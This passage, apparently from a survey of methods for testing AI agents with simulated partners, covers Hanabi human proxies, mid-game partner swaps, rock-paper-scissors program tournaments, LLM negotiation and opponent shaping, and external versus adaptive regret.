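Dizdarević and colleagues also paired proxies with clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 with two proxies, so the proxies had kept conventions compatible with the clone's. This is reassuring, but some agreement was bound to appear because the penalty had pulled the proxies towards those same clones.

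They then compared two habits. The first, how much a player knows about a card before playing it, is measured from 0 to 1 and was 0.44 in the two-player records and 0.43 and 0.44 for the two-player proxies. The second, how often a player gives a hint when one is available, was 47 per cent in the records and 45 and 48 per cent for the proxies. These are averages over whole games, and players who hint equally often can mean quite different things by their hints.

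The researchers also reviewed one game move by move and judged that 58 of its 66 moves followed the conventions in the records. They judged that most of the mistakes were of a kind people make, but one player failed to play a blue 3 that it should have played on three successive turns.

The held-out human games are the most independent of these checks, but the people in them played with partners who knew the same conventions. A proxy could predict the moves in those games well and still respond unlike a human to a partner who hints at random.

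### Why testers get only 1,000 games

Dizdarević and colleagues run the proxies on a server and do not offer them for download. They have released only 3,079 of the human games. Entrants register their experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run, with 1,000 games for each number of players. The server reveals only what a player in the game would see.

An agent can learn the quirks of a particular proxy. Hu and colleagues trained a best response to their BoardGameArena clone, and it averaged 23.19 points with that clone. It averaged 16.73 with 56 human volunteers of all levels and 21.21 with experts over 111 games. The volunteers included beginners, so their weaker play probably explains part of the drop. But Hu and colleagues thought 23.19 was suspiciously high for an agent with a much weaker partner, and suspected that the agent had fitted itself to flaws in the clone. Unlimited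 practice with the challenge's proxies would make the same problem more likely. Registration also makes it harder to enter many versions of an agent and report only the best.

A thousand games give a fairly precise average. Even if half an agent's games scored 0 and the other half 20, the standard error would be about 0.3 points. The rule's drawback is that one run cannot show how much the score would vary if the researcher trained the agent again.

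### Do the proxies stand in for people?

The proxies' parameters never change, but the proxies remember the game so far and react to their partner's moves. Dizdarević and colleagues say that after an unexpected move, a proxy will take into account that its partner uses other conventions. That is plausible, but every game in the human records follows the same set of conventions, so the proxies had little data from which to learn this.

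The proxies also have no memory of earlier games. A person who lost the last game because the ego agent misread a hint might give a different hint next time, or ask what went wrong. So at best, the proxies represent someone playing with the agent for the first time.

They also come from a particular community, hanab.live players who teach one another a published system of conventions called H-Group. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that play still varies widely, because players combine the techniques differently and know different numbers of them. But ordinary players outside the community may never have heard of these conventions. When Hu and colleagues paired human experts with their 56 volunteers, the teams averaged 14.54 points, compared with 23.14 when the volunteer was also an expert.

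The records leave out bad games too. The lowest score among the 101,096 two-player games is 1, so they include no games where the players lost all three lives and scored zero. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) examined a separate set of 425 two-player games from the same website. These averaged 18.52 points, and about a fifth scored below 13. A proxy that scores zero once in a thousand games is much more reliable than many of the site's users.

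One way to represent more kinds of player is to build proxies of different strengths. Hu and colleagues combined a clone with a search that estimates the value $Q(a)$ of each move by simulating the rest of the game. Their program chooses moves with probability

$$P(a) \propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

A large $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to the clone, and a small one gives the search more influence. A network was trained on games played at several settings. Generating those games took 42 hours on 500 graphics processors. Copies of this network averaged 21.81 points together at the most clone-like setting and 22.66 at the strongest. All the settings were stronger than the clone, so this method adds good players but no beginners.

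Fukushima and Puphal also tested what cloning preserves, one convention at a time. For each card played, they calculated the chance that the play would fail if hints meant only what they literally say, then compared this with how often such plays actually failed. Players who share conventions fail less often than the calculated chance. One such convention is the "finesse", where a player hints at one card and the partner answers by playing another. In one situation of this kind, the calculated chance of failure averaged 70 per cent, but people failed only 6 per cent of the time.

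They then trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's public games and paired it with a strong Hanabi program. The clone had learned the most common convention, playing a card straight after a hint about its colour, but not the finesse. After a colour hint about some other card, people beat the literal odds by 61 percentage points, while the clone did no better than those odds. When the clone played its newest card without a hint about that card, it failed 95 per cent of the time. Such plays make up only about 1 per cent of plays in the public games, so the clone had few examples.

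This doesn't test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from about 60 times as many two-player games and then practised. When Fukushima and Puphal cloned another program, the clones kept more of its conventions as the number of games grew, so the proxies may have kept the finesse. The published validation can't show whether they did, because losing such a rare convention would barely change their 63 per cent accuracy. If the proxies lack the finesse, they will respond badly to an ego agent that uses it correctly, and the challenge won't penalise an agent that can't read it.

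Testers can also check a result with a second stand-in for the same community. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested agents with the challenge's proxies and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that members of the Hanabi community wrote to follow H-Group conventions. They gave language models a written description of the basic conventions and had them write Hanabi programs. They then trained an agent by self-play while pulling it towards the moves that such a program would choose. This agent scored higher than the other agents tested, both with the proxies and with the bot. High scores with two stand-ins built in such different ways are better evidence than a high score with only one, but both stand-ins represent the same conventions.

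Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that properly validating the proxies requires games with people, which they leave to future work. More generally, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely check whether rankings from artificial partners hold with real people. It describes a planned study in which 100 participants will each play alone and with four types of agent, to see whether the ranking holds.

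### Proxies in other games

*JaxAHT* includes partners derived from human play for two of its three games and refers Hanabi users to the challenge's proxies. The Overcooked partners are clones trained on Carroll and colleagues' recordings. For Level-Based Foraging, the researchers collected new records of human play and trained a proxy by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from that play, much as the Hanabi proxies were trained.

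They recruited 180 people online. Each person played ten games of up to 50 steps with a program, either one of the hand-written foragers or an agent trained by self-play. The first two games were practice. They then removed people who seemed not to be trying, such as those who scored nothing in at least five of the remaining eight games, and kept 1,299 games.

These people never played with one another. That helps in one respect, because the records show how people respond to programs, which is the situation in the test. But most of the programs follow simple rules, such as always going for the nearest food, and people may respond differently to an agent that adapts to them. Removing the lowest scorers may also exclude people who were trying but couldn't work out what their partner was doing. The researchers report no games between people and the human-derived partners.

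## Simulated partners that switch, react or learn

People and adaptive programs change how they play over time, but a human proxy follows the same rule in every game, so testers also build change into their simulations. The simplest way is to replace one partner with another after a set number of steps, regardless of what the ego agent has done. The score then measures how fast the agent drops an outdated belief. A reactive partner responds to the ego agent's moves, so the score also depends on the responses those moves trigger. With a learning partner, the score is the result of both players adapting to each other.

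### The matching game reversed

The following agent does better overall than the fixed agent with the always-left and always-right partners. It also does better with the switching partner, which changes from left to right after round 5. The fixed agent matches the switching partner in the first five rounds and never again, while the following agent loses only round 6, when it repeats the left it saw in round 5.

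The ranking reverses with the copying partner. The fixed agent fails to score only in the first round, while the following agent and the partner keep swapping moves, so that agent never scores.

| Partner | Fixed agent | Following agent |
|---|---|---|
| Always-left | 10 | 10 |
| Always-right | 0 | 9 |
| Switching | 5 | 9 |
| Copying | 9 | 0 |

The following agent expects its partner to play the same move as in the last round. That works when the partner changes independently of the agent, but it fails when the agent's own changes make the partner keep changing. One fix is for the agent to repeat its own last move whenever it has missed twice in a row. It then still scores 9 with the switching partner and now scores 8 with the copying partner, because it plays right again in round 3 and their moves match from then on. The always-left, always-right and switching partners never make the following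 agent miss twice in a row, so a test with only those three would not show that the rule is needed.

A tester can also measure how much of a score comes from the partner's reactions. With the fixed agent, the copying partner plays right once and then left nine times. If the tester replays those ten moves to the following agent, regardless of what the agent does, the agent scores 8. In the live game it scores 0, so its effect on the partner lowers its score by 8 points.

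### Swapping the partner partway through

Scheduled swaps are the most common of these tests in cooperative games. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes one for TALENTS, an agent that plays a harder version of Overcooked with two recipes and timed orders. TALENTS learns a set of partner types from recorded play by other programs. During a game, each type $c$ predicts the partner's next action, and the agent plays the response suited to the type with the highest weight $w_c$. After each step it updates the weights in two stages:

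$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the negative log-probability that type $c$ gave to the action the partner took, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $K$ is the number of types. The first stage shifts weight toward types that predict well. The second, called fixed share, gives every type a small equal portion of the total weight, so none can fall below $\alpha/K$.

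Sharing helps in the matching game, for example, when there are two types, one that plays left with probability 0.9 and one that plays right with probability 0.9, and $\eta$ is 1. Without sharing, five lefts from the switching partner put the left type ahead by about 59,000 to 1, and it takes five rights to bring the two level. An agent that assumes its partner is the leading type (and plays left when the two are level) scores 5, no better than the fixed agent. With sharing at $\alpha = 0.1$, the right type takes the lead after two rights, and the agent scores 8.

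In the Overcooked test, the researchers paired TALENTS with a partner it had not met in training, then replaced that partner at step 1,200, halfway through the episode, with one that had different preferences. In the same test, a version of TALENTS without the sharing stage failed to update its belief about its partner and earned less in the second half. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) attribute this to a bias towards the first partner that had become too strong to undo, in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, a shorter paper on the same agent. Their averages cover four kitchen layouts. Because the two versions differ in only one line of the algorithm, the comparison is good evidence that sharing helps after an abrupt swap.

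Quick forgetting can also lower an agent's score. The mostly-left partner plays left 60 per cent of the time and never changes. With this partner, the fixed agent averages 6 points, while the following agent, which reacts to every stray right, averages 5.3. A test made up only of clean swaps favours the agent with the shortest memory, so it also needs some noisy partners that stay the same.

Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, counted how many episodes an agent needs to recover. CooT is a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Its input includes the last five episodes with the current partner, and it is trained to predict the action that the best response to that partner would take. The network stays fixed during the test, so the agent adapts only through changes in its input.

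CooT played with three partners on Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout. Training had penalized "Active" for staying on the same tile, rewarded "Still" for doing so, and heavily penalized "Dish-averse" for picking up dishes. CooT played a few episodes with one partner before a sudden switch to another. It was considered recovered once it reached the return it gets with the new partner when there is no switch.

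| Pair of partners | Episodes to recover, first to second | Episodes to recover, second to first |
|---|---|---|
| Active and Still | 6 | 5 |
| Active and Dish-averse | 6 | 2 |
| Still and Dish-averse | 2 | 1 |

CooT took 3.67 episodes on average to recover after a switch, and six at most, while agents that adapt by further training need thousands or millions of games. But the slowest recoveries don't require any skill at noticing a change, because CooT remembers only five episodes, and by the sixth episode after a switch all five are with the new partner. When CooT recovers in one or two episodes, its memory still includes games with the old partner. Either it gives more weight to recent games or the same play happens to suit both partners, and the episode counts don't show which.

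Wang and colleagues also varied the length of the memory. Coordination improved as the memory grew to five episodes, then got worse with longer memories, which they attribute to stale games. The partners' policies were frozen, but their behaviour still changed as CooT's own play improved, so the early games became a poor guide to the later ones.

### Recovery time, later reward and total reward

TALENTS and CooT use different measures, and the choice of measure matters. The table shows scores for five agents playing with the switching partner. "Belief without sharing" and "belief with sharing" are the two versions of the weighting rule worked out above.

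| Agent | Misses after the switch before its first match | Points in rounds 6 to 10 | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (always left) | Never matches | 0 | 5 |
| Always right | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Belief without sharing | Never matches | 0 | 5 |
| Belief with sharing | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Following | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Ranking agents by reward after the change puts the always-right agent first, although it never adapts and just happens to suit the second partner. Running every swap in both directions exposes this, because the same agent scores nothing after a swap from right to left. CooT's results show that the two directions can differ widely for the same pair, with six episodes in one direction and two in the other.

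Comparing an agent's reward before and after the swap is also risky, because the second partner may be a weaker cook and the players started the first half with an empty kitchen. Comparing two agents that went through the same swap, as in the TALENTS test, is safer.

Recovery time can mislead if the target is the agent's own usual score with the new partner. The fixed agent's usual score with an always-right partner is 0, so by that standard it recovers the moment the switch happens. A short recovery time is impressive only if the target score is high. On Coordination Ring, with partners that didn't change, CooT averaged 47 per cent of the best response's score, and one of the comparison agents averaged 49 per cent. An agent can therefore recover fully there and still earn only about half the best response's score. Recovery time can also be noisy. CooT's average return on that layout was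 about 38, or roughly two soups, so one lucky soup could make an agent appear to have recovered early unless the tester averages over many runs.

Total reward is the hardest measure to game, but it depends heavily on when the partner switches and how long the test runs. If the switching partner went on playing right for 100 rounds, the following agent would miss one of them and the belief without sharing would miss six. Their scores would be 99 and 94, which are close even though one adapts much faster. The delay for the belief without sharing also grows with the length of the first phase, because it must see as many rights as it saw lefts before the two counts are equal. A tester who reports the switch time, the reward at each step after it and the same agent's reward with no switch gives readers enough to work out the other measures.

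### Partners that can follow as well as lead

A partner in a cooperative game may be able to play several conventions and settle on whichever one the ego agent seems to prefer. *ConventionPlay* builds test partners like this in two layers. The first is a set of hand-written policies that each stick to one convention, and the second is a set of agents trained as best responses to a limited selection of those policies. The paper compares these agents to people who speak different sets of languages. Each one follows the ego agent, but only to a convention it knows.

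In one of the games, a rendezvous, two players move across a plane and earn points by meeting at one of four landmarks. When the landmarks have different values, the ego agent has to find out which ones its partner will follow it to. The agent's score is a percentage of the most that any agent could earn given the partner's repertoire, so it is not penalized if its partner never learned to go to the best landmark.

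| Ego agent | Partners with one convention | Partners with several |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the one-convention partners | 92.6 ± 6.2 | 78.5 ± 3.1 |
| FCP | 94.4 ± 2.8 | 74.2 ± 2.9 |
| SyKLRBR, trained on a ladder of increasingly sophisticated partners | 94.3 ± 1.9 | 81.1 ± 1.5 |
| ConventionPlay | 96.1 ± 0.4 | 88.8 ± 2.2 |

The four agents score about the same with one-convention partners, but their scores span nearly 15 points with the more flexible ones. The weaker agents tend to accept the first convention that works, while ConventionPlay's agent heads for the most valuable landmark first and settles for another only if its partner doesn't follow.

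When all four landmarks had the same value, every agent scored between 98 and 99 per cent with the flexible partners. Agents had nothing to gain by leading, so the test could not separate leaders from followers. Reactive partners don't automatically make a test harder. In a simpler matching game with equal payoffs, all the agents scored higher with flexible partners than with rigid ones, because a partner that adapts does part of the coordinating.

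### Partners that answer in kind

In games that mix cooperation and competition, an agent's score depends partly on how its partner responds to bad treatment. *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems* (Pedersen and Crandall, 2026) tests agents in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players gain 3 if they both cooperate and lose 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gains 5 and the other player loses 3. Each agent's competitive score comes from games with a partner that always defects, and its cooperative score comes from games with tit-for-tat and with a copy of itself. Both scores run from about 0 for the worst sensible play to 1 for the best, and the agent's overall "adaptability" is the lower of the two.

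An agent that always defects gets a perfect competitive score, since defecting is the best reply to a defector. Its cooperative score is only about 0.03, because tit-for-tat gives it 5 points in the first round and then defects for the remaining 29. One of Pedersen and Crandall's trained networks scored similarly, with 0.97 for competition and 0.06 for cooperation. It would have looked nearly perfect if tested only with the always-defecting partner. The more balanced networks, which began training with a phase of purely random exploration, scored around 0.7 and 0.6.

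They also took the minimum for each trained network before averaging. In a hunting game with three players, who could chase a hare alone or a stag together, 41 of the 90 networks trained with the standard method of exploration always chased the hare and 49 always chased the stag, whoever they were with. The networks' average scores were between 0.38 and 0.66 on both measures, which looks like middling skill at each. Taking the minimum first gave average adaptability scores of 0.07 to 0.13, a much fairer description of agents that never adapt.

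### A tournament of old rock-paper-scissors programs

*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) combines stationary, drifting and reactive partners in one test. The partners are 43 programs from two competitions that Darse Billings ran in the early 2000s. Each game has 1,000 throws, and each throw scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. One program always plays rock, and another follows the digits of pi. Two bias their throws according to recent play, and the bias grows over time. Others play whatever beats the opponent's previous throw or its most frequent one. The strongest, such as Iocaine Powder and Greenberg, run many predictors at once and check which would have won most so far, including predictors that assume the opponent is predicting the program's own throws.

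The researchers report an agent's average winnings against all 43 programs and the most that any one program wins from it. They subtract the second number from the first to get a single score.

| Agent | Average winnings | Most lost to one program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| PopRL, trained against the 43 programs | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 201 | 46 | 155 |
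| Random throws | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

Random throws are the equilibrium strategy, and no opponent can beat them in the long run (the 9 is sampling noise). They also win nothing on average against a program that always plays rock. Average winnings alone would be a poor measure of the risk an agent takes to exploit a weak opponent, and ranking agents only by their worst loss would favor those that never try to exploit anyone.

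The tension appears in a family of simple learning rules that keep separate statistics for each recent situation. One of them, SAOL, averaged 67 points and lost at most 35 to any program when it ignored context. Using the last round as context raised its average to 178 and its worst loss to 91. With the last two rounds as context, it averaged 171 and its worst loss was 155. As the agent reacted more closely to its opponents, it became easier for one of them to predict.

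Lanctot and colleagues had the language model predict the opponent's next throw from the history, and a program then played the throw that beats it. This setup removes the gap that Riemer and colleagues found between predicting a partner and acting on the prediction, so the score of 201 measures the model's predictions more than its play. Model size mattered a great deal, and the smallest Chinchilla model, with 400 million parameters, had a difference of −213. All these models are old, and the benchmark's standing result is that none of the learning agents of 2023 beat two hand-written programs from about twenty years earlier.

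An agent's score also depends on whether it trained against the programs it is tested on. A network that trained against all 43 reached about 220. When the researchers held ten programs out of training, the same kind of network averaged 120 to 130 against those ten. The programs carry nothing over from one game to the next, so the benchmark has no learning partners. The researchers propose a version in which programs join and leave the population over time.

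### Partners that learn between games

If the partner learns, the ranking of the agents can depend on the length of the test. Suppose that a partner in the matching game plays one move throughout each 10-round game, starting with right, and in the next game plays whichever move the ego agent played more often. The fixed agent always plays left, so it scores 0 in the first game and 10 in every later game, once the partner has switched to left. The following agent opens each game with left and then switches to right, so it scores 9 every time and the partner keeps playing right. The following agent leads by 9 to 0 after one game, the two are level at 90 after ten games, and the fixed agent leads from then on.

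If a match on left is instead worth 2 points, the fixed agent overtakes the following agent after only two games (20 points to 18), because it has taught its partner the better move. The following agent keeps playing right forever. Both results depend on the partner as well as the ego agent. A different learner, such as one that copied the first move of each game, would have produced different totals for the same two agents.

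Language models that remember earlier games are learning partners in this sense, although their parameters stay frozen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, studied them in repeated negotiation. The seller's item cost 43 to make, and the buyer can pay up to 63. Each knows only its own figure. If they agree on a price, the buyer earns 63 minus the price and the seller earns the price minus 43.

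Liu and colleagues first let two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times in a row, with the full record of earlier games in their input. They gave each copy one of seven styles, such as cunning, desperate or tit-for-tat, and tried all 49 pairings. No style was best against every other. In most pairings, the first agent's average reward was about the same in the last five games as in the first five, which they take as a failure to adapt.

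That reading is plausible, but the measure can't establish it. Whenever the two sides reach a deal, their rewards add up to 20, so two negotiators who improve equally fast will each show a flat line. A rising line may mean only that the opponent got worse.

Liu and colleagues' remedy gives the agent more computation at each turn. A second model reads the earlier games and imitates the opponent. The agent drafts five strategies, simulates the rest of the negotiation against this imitation with each one, and chooses the strategy that ends best. They compared this method with the plain agent and several other ways of spending extra computation, using Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 in both roles of two negotiation games. It brought the largest gain in 11 of the 12 combinations, though many of the error margins overlap. Turning on a model's extended reasoning sometimes lowered its reward.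 The method's advantage remained when they redrew the private limits before every game, so the agent had learned something about how its opponent bargains and not just its private limit.

A simulated opponent allows a check that is impossible with a human one. The researchers took the agent's candidate strategies at a given moment and found which would have done best with the actual opponent program. The imitation's choice matched that strategy more often as the games went on. This is direct evidence of learning about the partner, which the reward curve can't provide.

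The imitation's weakness is that it copies the opponent's average behaviour over all past games, so it in effect treats the opponent as stationary. Liu and colleagues defend this by proving that, in simple games, the approach does nearly as well in the long run as the best single strategy would have. But with the switching partner, the best single move earns only 5 points out of 10.

An agent can also set out to influence what its partner learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests this with two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In the baseline, both copies learn naively, each updating its parameters after every 20-round episode to raise its own reward. In the main experiment, one copy becomes the shaper. It plays five episodes in a row and sees a running count of past outcomes, while its opponent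 updates after each episode. The shaper updates its own parameters only at the end, to raise its total reward over all five episodes, so it has a reason to give up reward early if that changes what the opponent learns.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
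| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

These are average rewards per round over 100 games that each pair played after training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive pair ended in mutual defection. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady so that the opponent kept cooperating, and then slowly withdrew the rest. Its opponent received a tenth of the reward it would have got by always defecting. In the stag hunt, 90 per cent of the naive pairs ended up hunting hare separately, while the shaper led its opponent to hunt stag, which gave both of them three times the reward.

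The shaper scores 3.96 in both games, so its score alone can't distinguish exploiting a partner from helping it. A test with learning partners has to report both players' rewards. The result also gives very little indication of how the shaper would do with other partners. Against one that always defects, it could earn at most 1.00 per round. Testing the naive learner only with fixed partners would not have shown how easily another player could train it to lose. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that they used one small model and games with two actions, and that agents that can talk might shape each other quite differently.

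### Crediting one change when everyone is changing

When several agents learn at once, a developer who revises one of them can't tell from its score whether the revision helped. Suppose the fixed agent scores 10 with the always-left partner. Its developer replaces it with the following agent, and in the same week the partner's developer replaces the always-left partner with the switching one. The score drops to 9, so the revision looks like a mistake. But the fixed agent would have scored 5 with the switching partner, so the revision added 4 points.

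Saved copies of the partners, or snapshots, solve this by holding one side still. The tester runs the old and the new version of the agent with the same frozen partner and compares the scores. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness*, built a method called OASE around this comparison. Four language-model agents bid in sealed auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each agent follows up to five written rules, and the first set includes bidding 90 per cent of what the item is worth to it. After every 20 auctions, an editor model proposes four revisions to each agent's rules. OASE then estimates what a revision $S'$ adds to the current rules $S$:

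$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[u(S';\,\omega_k,\xi_k) - u(S;\,\omega_k,\xi_k)\Big]$$

Here $u$ is the agent's payoff, $\omega_k$ is a snapshot of the other agents from one of the last eight generations, and $\xi_k$ is the random seed that determines what the item is worth to each bidder. Both sets of rules face the same opponents and the same item values. OASE runs 64 of these paired comparisons and adopts a revision only if the average gain is at least 0.005.

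Giving both versions of an agent's rules the same random draws makes the estimated difference between them more precise. If the agent draws a low valuation, both versions will probably earn nothing, so the low draw doesn't affect the difference. In the auctions, the paired estimate had half the variance of one that used separate random draws, so it needed half as many auctions for the same precision.

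Zhang and colleagues compared OASE with a method that revises the rules from each agent's own results without any such check. Over 15 generations and 20 runs, the unchecked method made 3.98 revisions per generation out of a possible four, and OASE made 0.78. In theory, four equally placed bidders should each bid three quarters of their valuation. The unchecked agents drifted to an average of 0.133 away from that benchmark, while the OASE agents finished 0.057 away. In a second game, where four firms choose how much to produce, the gap was smaller, with distances of 0.077 for the unchecked agents and 0.065 for the OASE agents.

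In the auctions, OASE mostly stopped the agents from drifting but didn't bring them steadily closer to the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues are cautious about the cause because they didn't run OASE without its acceptance rule or with unpaired tests, so the experiments don't show which part was responsible.

Test results also depend on which snapshot the tester chooses. In the developer's example, the following agent gains nothing over the fixed agent with the old always-left partner, so a tester who used only that snapshot would reject a revision worth 4 points with the new partner. OASE's snapshots replace the memory each opponent had built up with a neutral one, which removes a source of noise along with some of what made the opponent behave as it did. A snapshot also doesn't revise its rules in response to the agent being tested, so a bidding rule may do well against last week's opponents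 but be easy for them to exploit once they have seen it.

The last gap appears when all agents adopt their revisions at the same moment. Suppose two agents play the matching game, one always choosing left and the other always right, so they score 0. When each is tested with a snapshot of its partner, switching sides gains 10 points. Both switch, and they score 0 again. Drawing on several past generations, as OASE does, slows this swapping but doesn't end it, because the two agents' histories stay mirror images of each other. Adopting one agent's revision at a time would end it, because once the first agent had moved to right, the second would gain nothing by moving to left.

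## What to compare a score with when the partner adapts

When the partner is stationary, the best response's score is a clear standard for comparison. With the always-right partner, the best response plays right in all ten rounds of the matching game and scores 10. The following agent, which opens with left and then repeats its partner's last move, scores 9. Its opening move lost it only one point, because the partner would have played right whatever the agent did.

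Always playing right also scores 10 with the copying partner, which opens with right and then repeats the ego agent's last move. The following agent scores 0 with it. In the game between the following agent and the copying partner, the partner alternated between right and left, so repeating one move would have matched only five of its choices. A score of 10 was possible only because the partner would have behaved differently with a different agent. A tester has to decide whether the comparison score should allow for such changes in the partner's behaviour.

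### External and adaptive regret

Let $E$ be a list of comparison strategies, such as "always left" and "always right", and let $u(a,b)$ be the ego agent's points when it chooses $a$ and its partner chooses $b$. External regret keeps the partner's moves as they were:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{e \in E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(e, b_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t)$$

Adaptive regret lets the partner respond to the comparison strategy from the first round:

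$$R_{\text{adapt}} = \max_{e \in E} J(e,\sigma) - J(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here is the game between the following agent and the copying partner, with the partner's responses to an agent that always plays right:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following agent | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | R |
| Copying partner | R | L | R | L | R | L | R | L | R | L |
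| Copying partner with an always-right agent | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R | R |

Either fixed move would have matched five of the partner's actual choices, so the external regret is 5 − 0 = 5. Always playing right in a live game would have scored 10, so the adaptive regret is 10 − 0 = 10.

The two regret formulas give the same result when the partner's moves don't depend on the agent's. With the always-right partner, the agent that follows its partner has a regret of 1 by either formula. With the switching partner, that agent scores 9 and either fixed move scores 5, so both regrets are −4. Regret can be negative because a single repeated move is a weak comparison when the partner's moves change over time.

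Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, use tit-for-tat to criticise external regret. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player 0. Over ten rounds with tit-for-tat, the regrets point in opposite directions:

| Agent | Score | External regret | Adaptive regret |
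|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Always defects | 13 | 0 | 17 |

An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat for ten rounds has an external regret of 10, because defecting against the same ten cooperative moves would have earned 40 instead of 30. But tit-for-tat would not have cooperated in all ten rounds if the agent had defected.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that external regret describes an impossible situation, in which the partner reacts to the agent's actual moves while the agent makes different ones. An agent can also lower its external regret by reducing what its other moves would have earned. If one move always provokes the partner into making every move worthless in the next round, an agent that keeps playing it will earn almost nothing and have almost no external regret.

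In some games an agent can't keep both external and adaptive regret low. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, describe one in which an agent earns 0.5 for making the same move a third time in a row, 1 for changing after two identical moves, and 0 if its last two moves differed. An agent that always repeats one move earns 0.5 per round. No other fixed move would earn more, so its adaptive regret is zero, but changing would have earned 1 in any round, so its external regret grows by 0.5 each time. An agent that alternates between two moves adds no external regret after the opening rounds, because no move would have earned anything. But it scores nothing, so its adaptive regret grows by 0.5 per round. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears when both players use learning algorithms that have low external regret and whose play barely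 changes if the other player's last few moves change.

Researchers often use "policy regret" for adaptive regret over a limited number of rounds. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, note that "adaptive regret" also has an unrelated meaning, the largest external regret over any stretch of consecutive rounds.

The same distinction applies to partners that learn between games. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares an agent with the best fixed policy, scored against the partner's response after seeing that policy for several games. Suppose a match on left is worth 2 points, and the learning partner starts with right and then, in each later game, plays the move the ego agent played more often in the game before. Over ten games, the agent that follows its partner earns 90 points,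 all on right. Its external regret is 10, because it loses one point in each game's opening round. Its adaptive regret is 90, because always playing left would have earned nothing in the first game and 20 points in each of the other nine.

### When one early move settles the result

Adaptive regret can penalise an agent for something it had no way of knowing. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, give an example in which the ego agent has two moves, its partner has three, and the table shows the ego agent's reward:

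| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ego agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One possible partner plays 1 until the ego agent plays 2, then plays 3 forever. Another plays 2 until the ego agent plays 1, then plays 3 forever. Game theorists call such a strategy a grim trigger. An agent that knew which partner it had would average 2 points per round. An agent that doesn't know has to guess in the opening round. If it guesses wrong, it learns at once which partner it has, but it still gets only 1 point per round for the rest of the game.

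The agent's best strategy for both partners is to toss a coin for the opening move and keep to that move, which averages 1.5 with each. The adaptive regret is then 0.5 per round, and learning cannot reduce it. A tester who divided this agent's score by the best response's score would get 0.75, although no other agent could do better with both partners.

This problem also arises in games of finite length. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that for any learning algorithm there is an opponent that makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The opponent in their proof picks a move that the algorithm has some chance of making in the first round. If the algorithm makes that move first, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it plays. Otherwise it loses nothing. External regret is zero in both cases, because the agent's move in a round never affects its loss in that round.

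### Partners that let an agent recover

Loftin and Oliehoek then ask whether learning becomes possible if mistakes are never permanent. Earlier guarantees relied on a strong version of this condition, which they call flexibility. A partner is flexible if an agent can measure the long-run value $\mu_e$ of any comparison strategy $e$ by following it for a while, and the time this takes doesn't depend on what happened before. After any history $h$, if the agent follows $e$ for $s$ rounds, its average reward must satisfy

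$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{1}{s}\sum_{n=1}^{s} u(e, b_{|h|+n}) - \mu_e\right| \,\middle|\, h\right] \le c\,s^{-r}$$

for some constants $c$ and $r > 1/4$. The copying partner is flexible, because after any history it falls in with a repeated move within one round, so the error is at most $1/s$. A grim-trigger partner isn't, because the long-run value of a move depends on whether the agent has already set off the trigger. With flexible partners, an existing method called the strategic experts algorithm can avoid adaptive regret in the long run.

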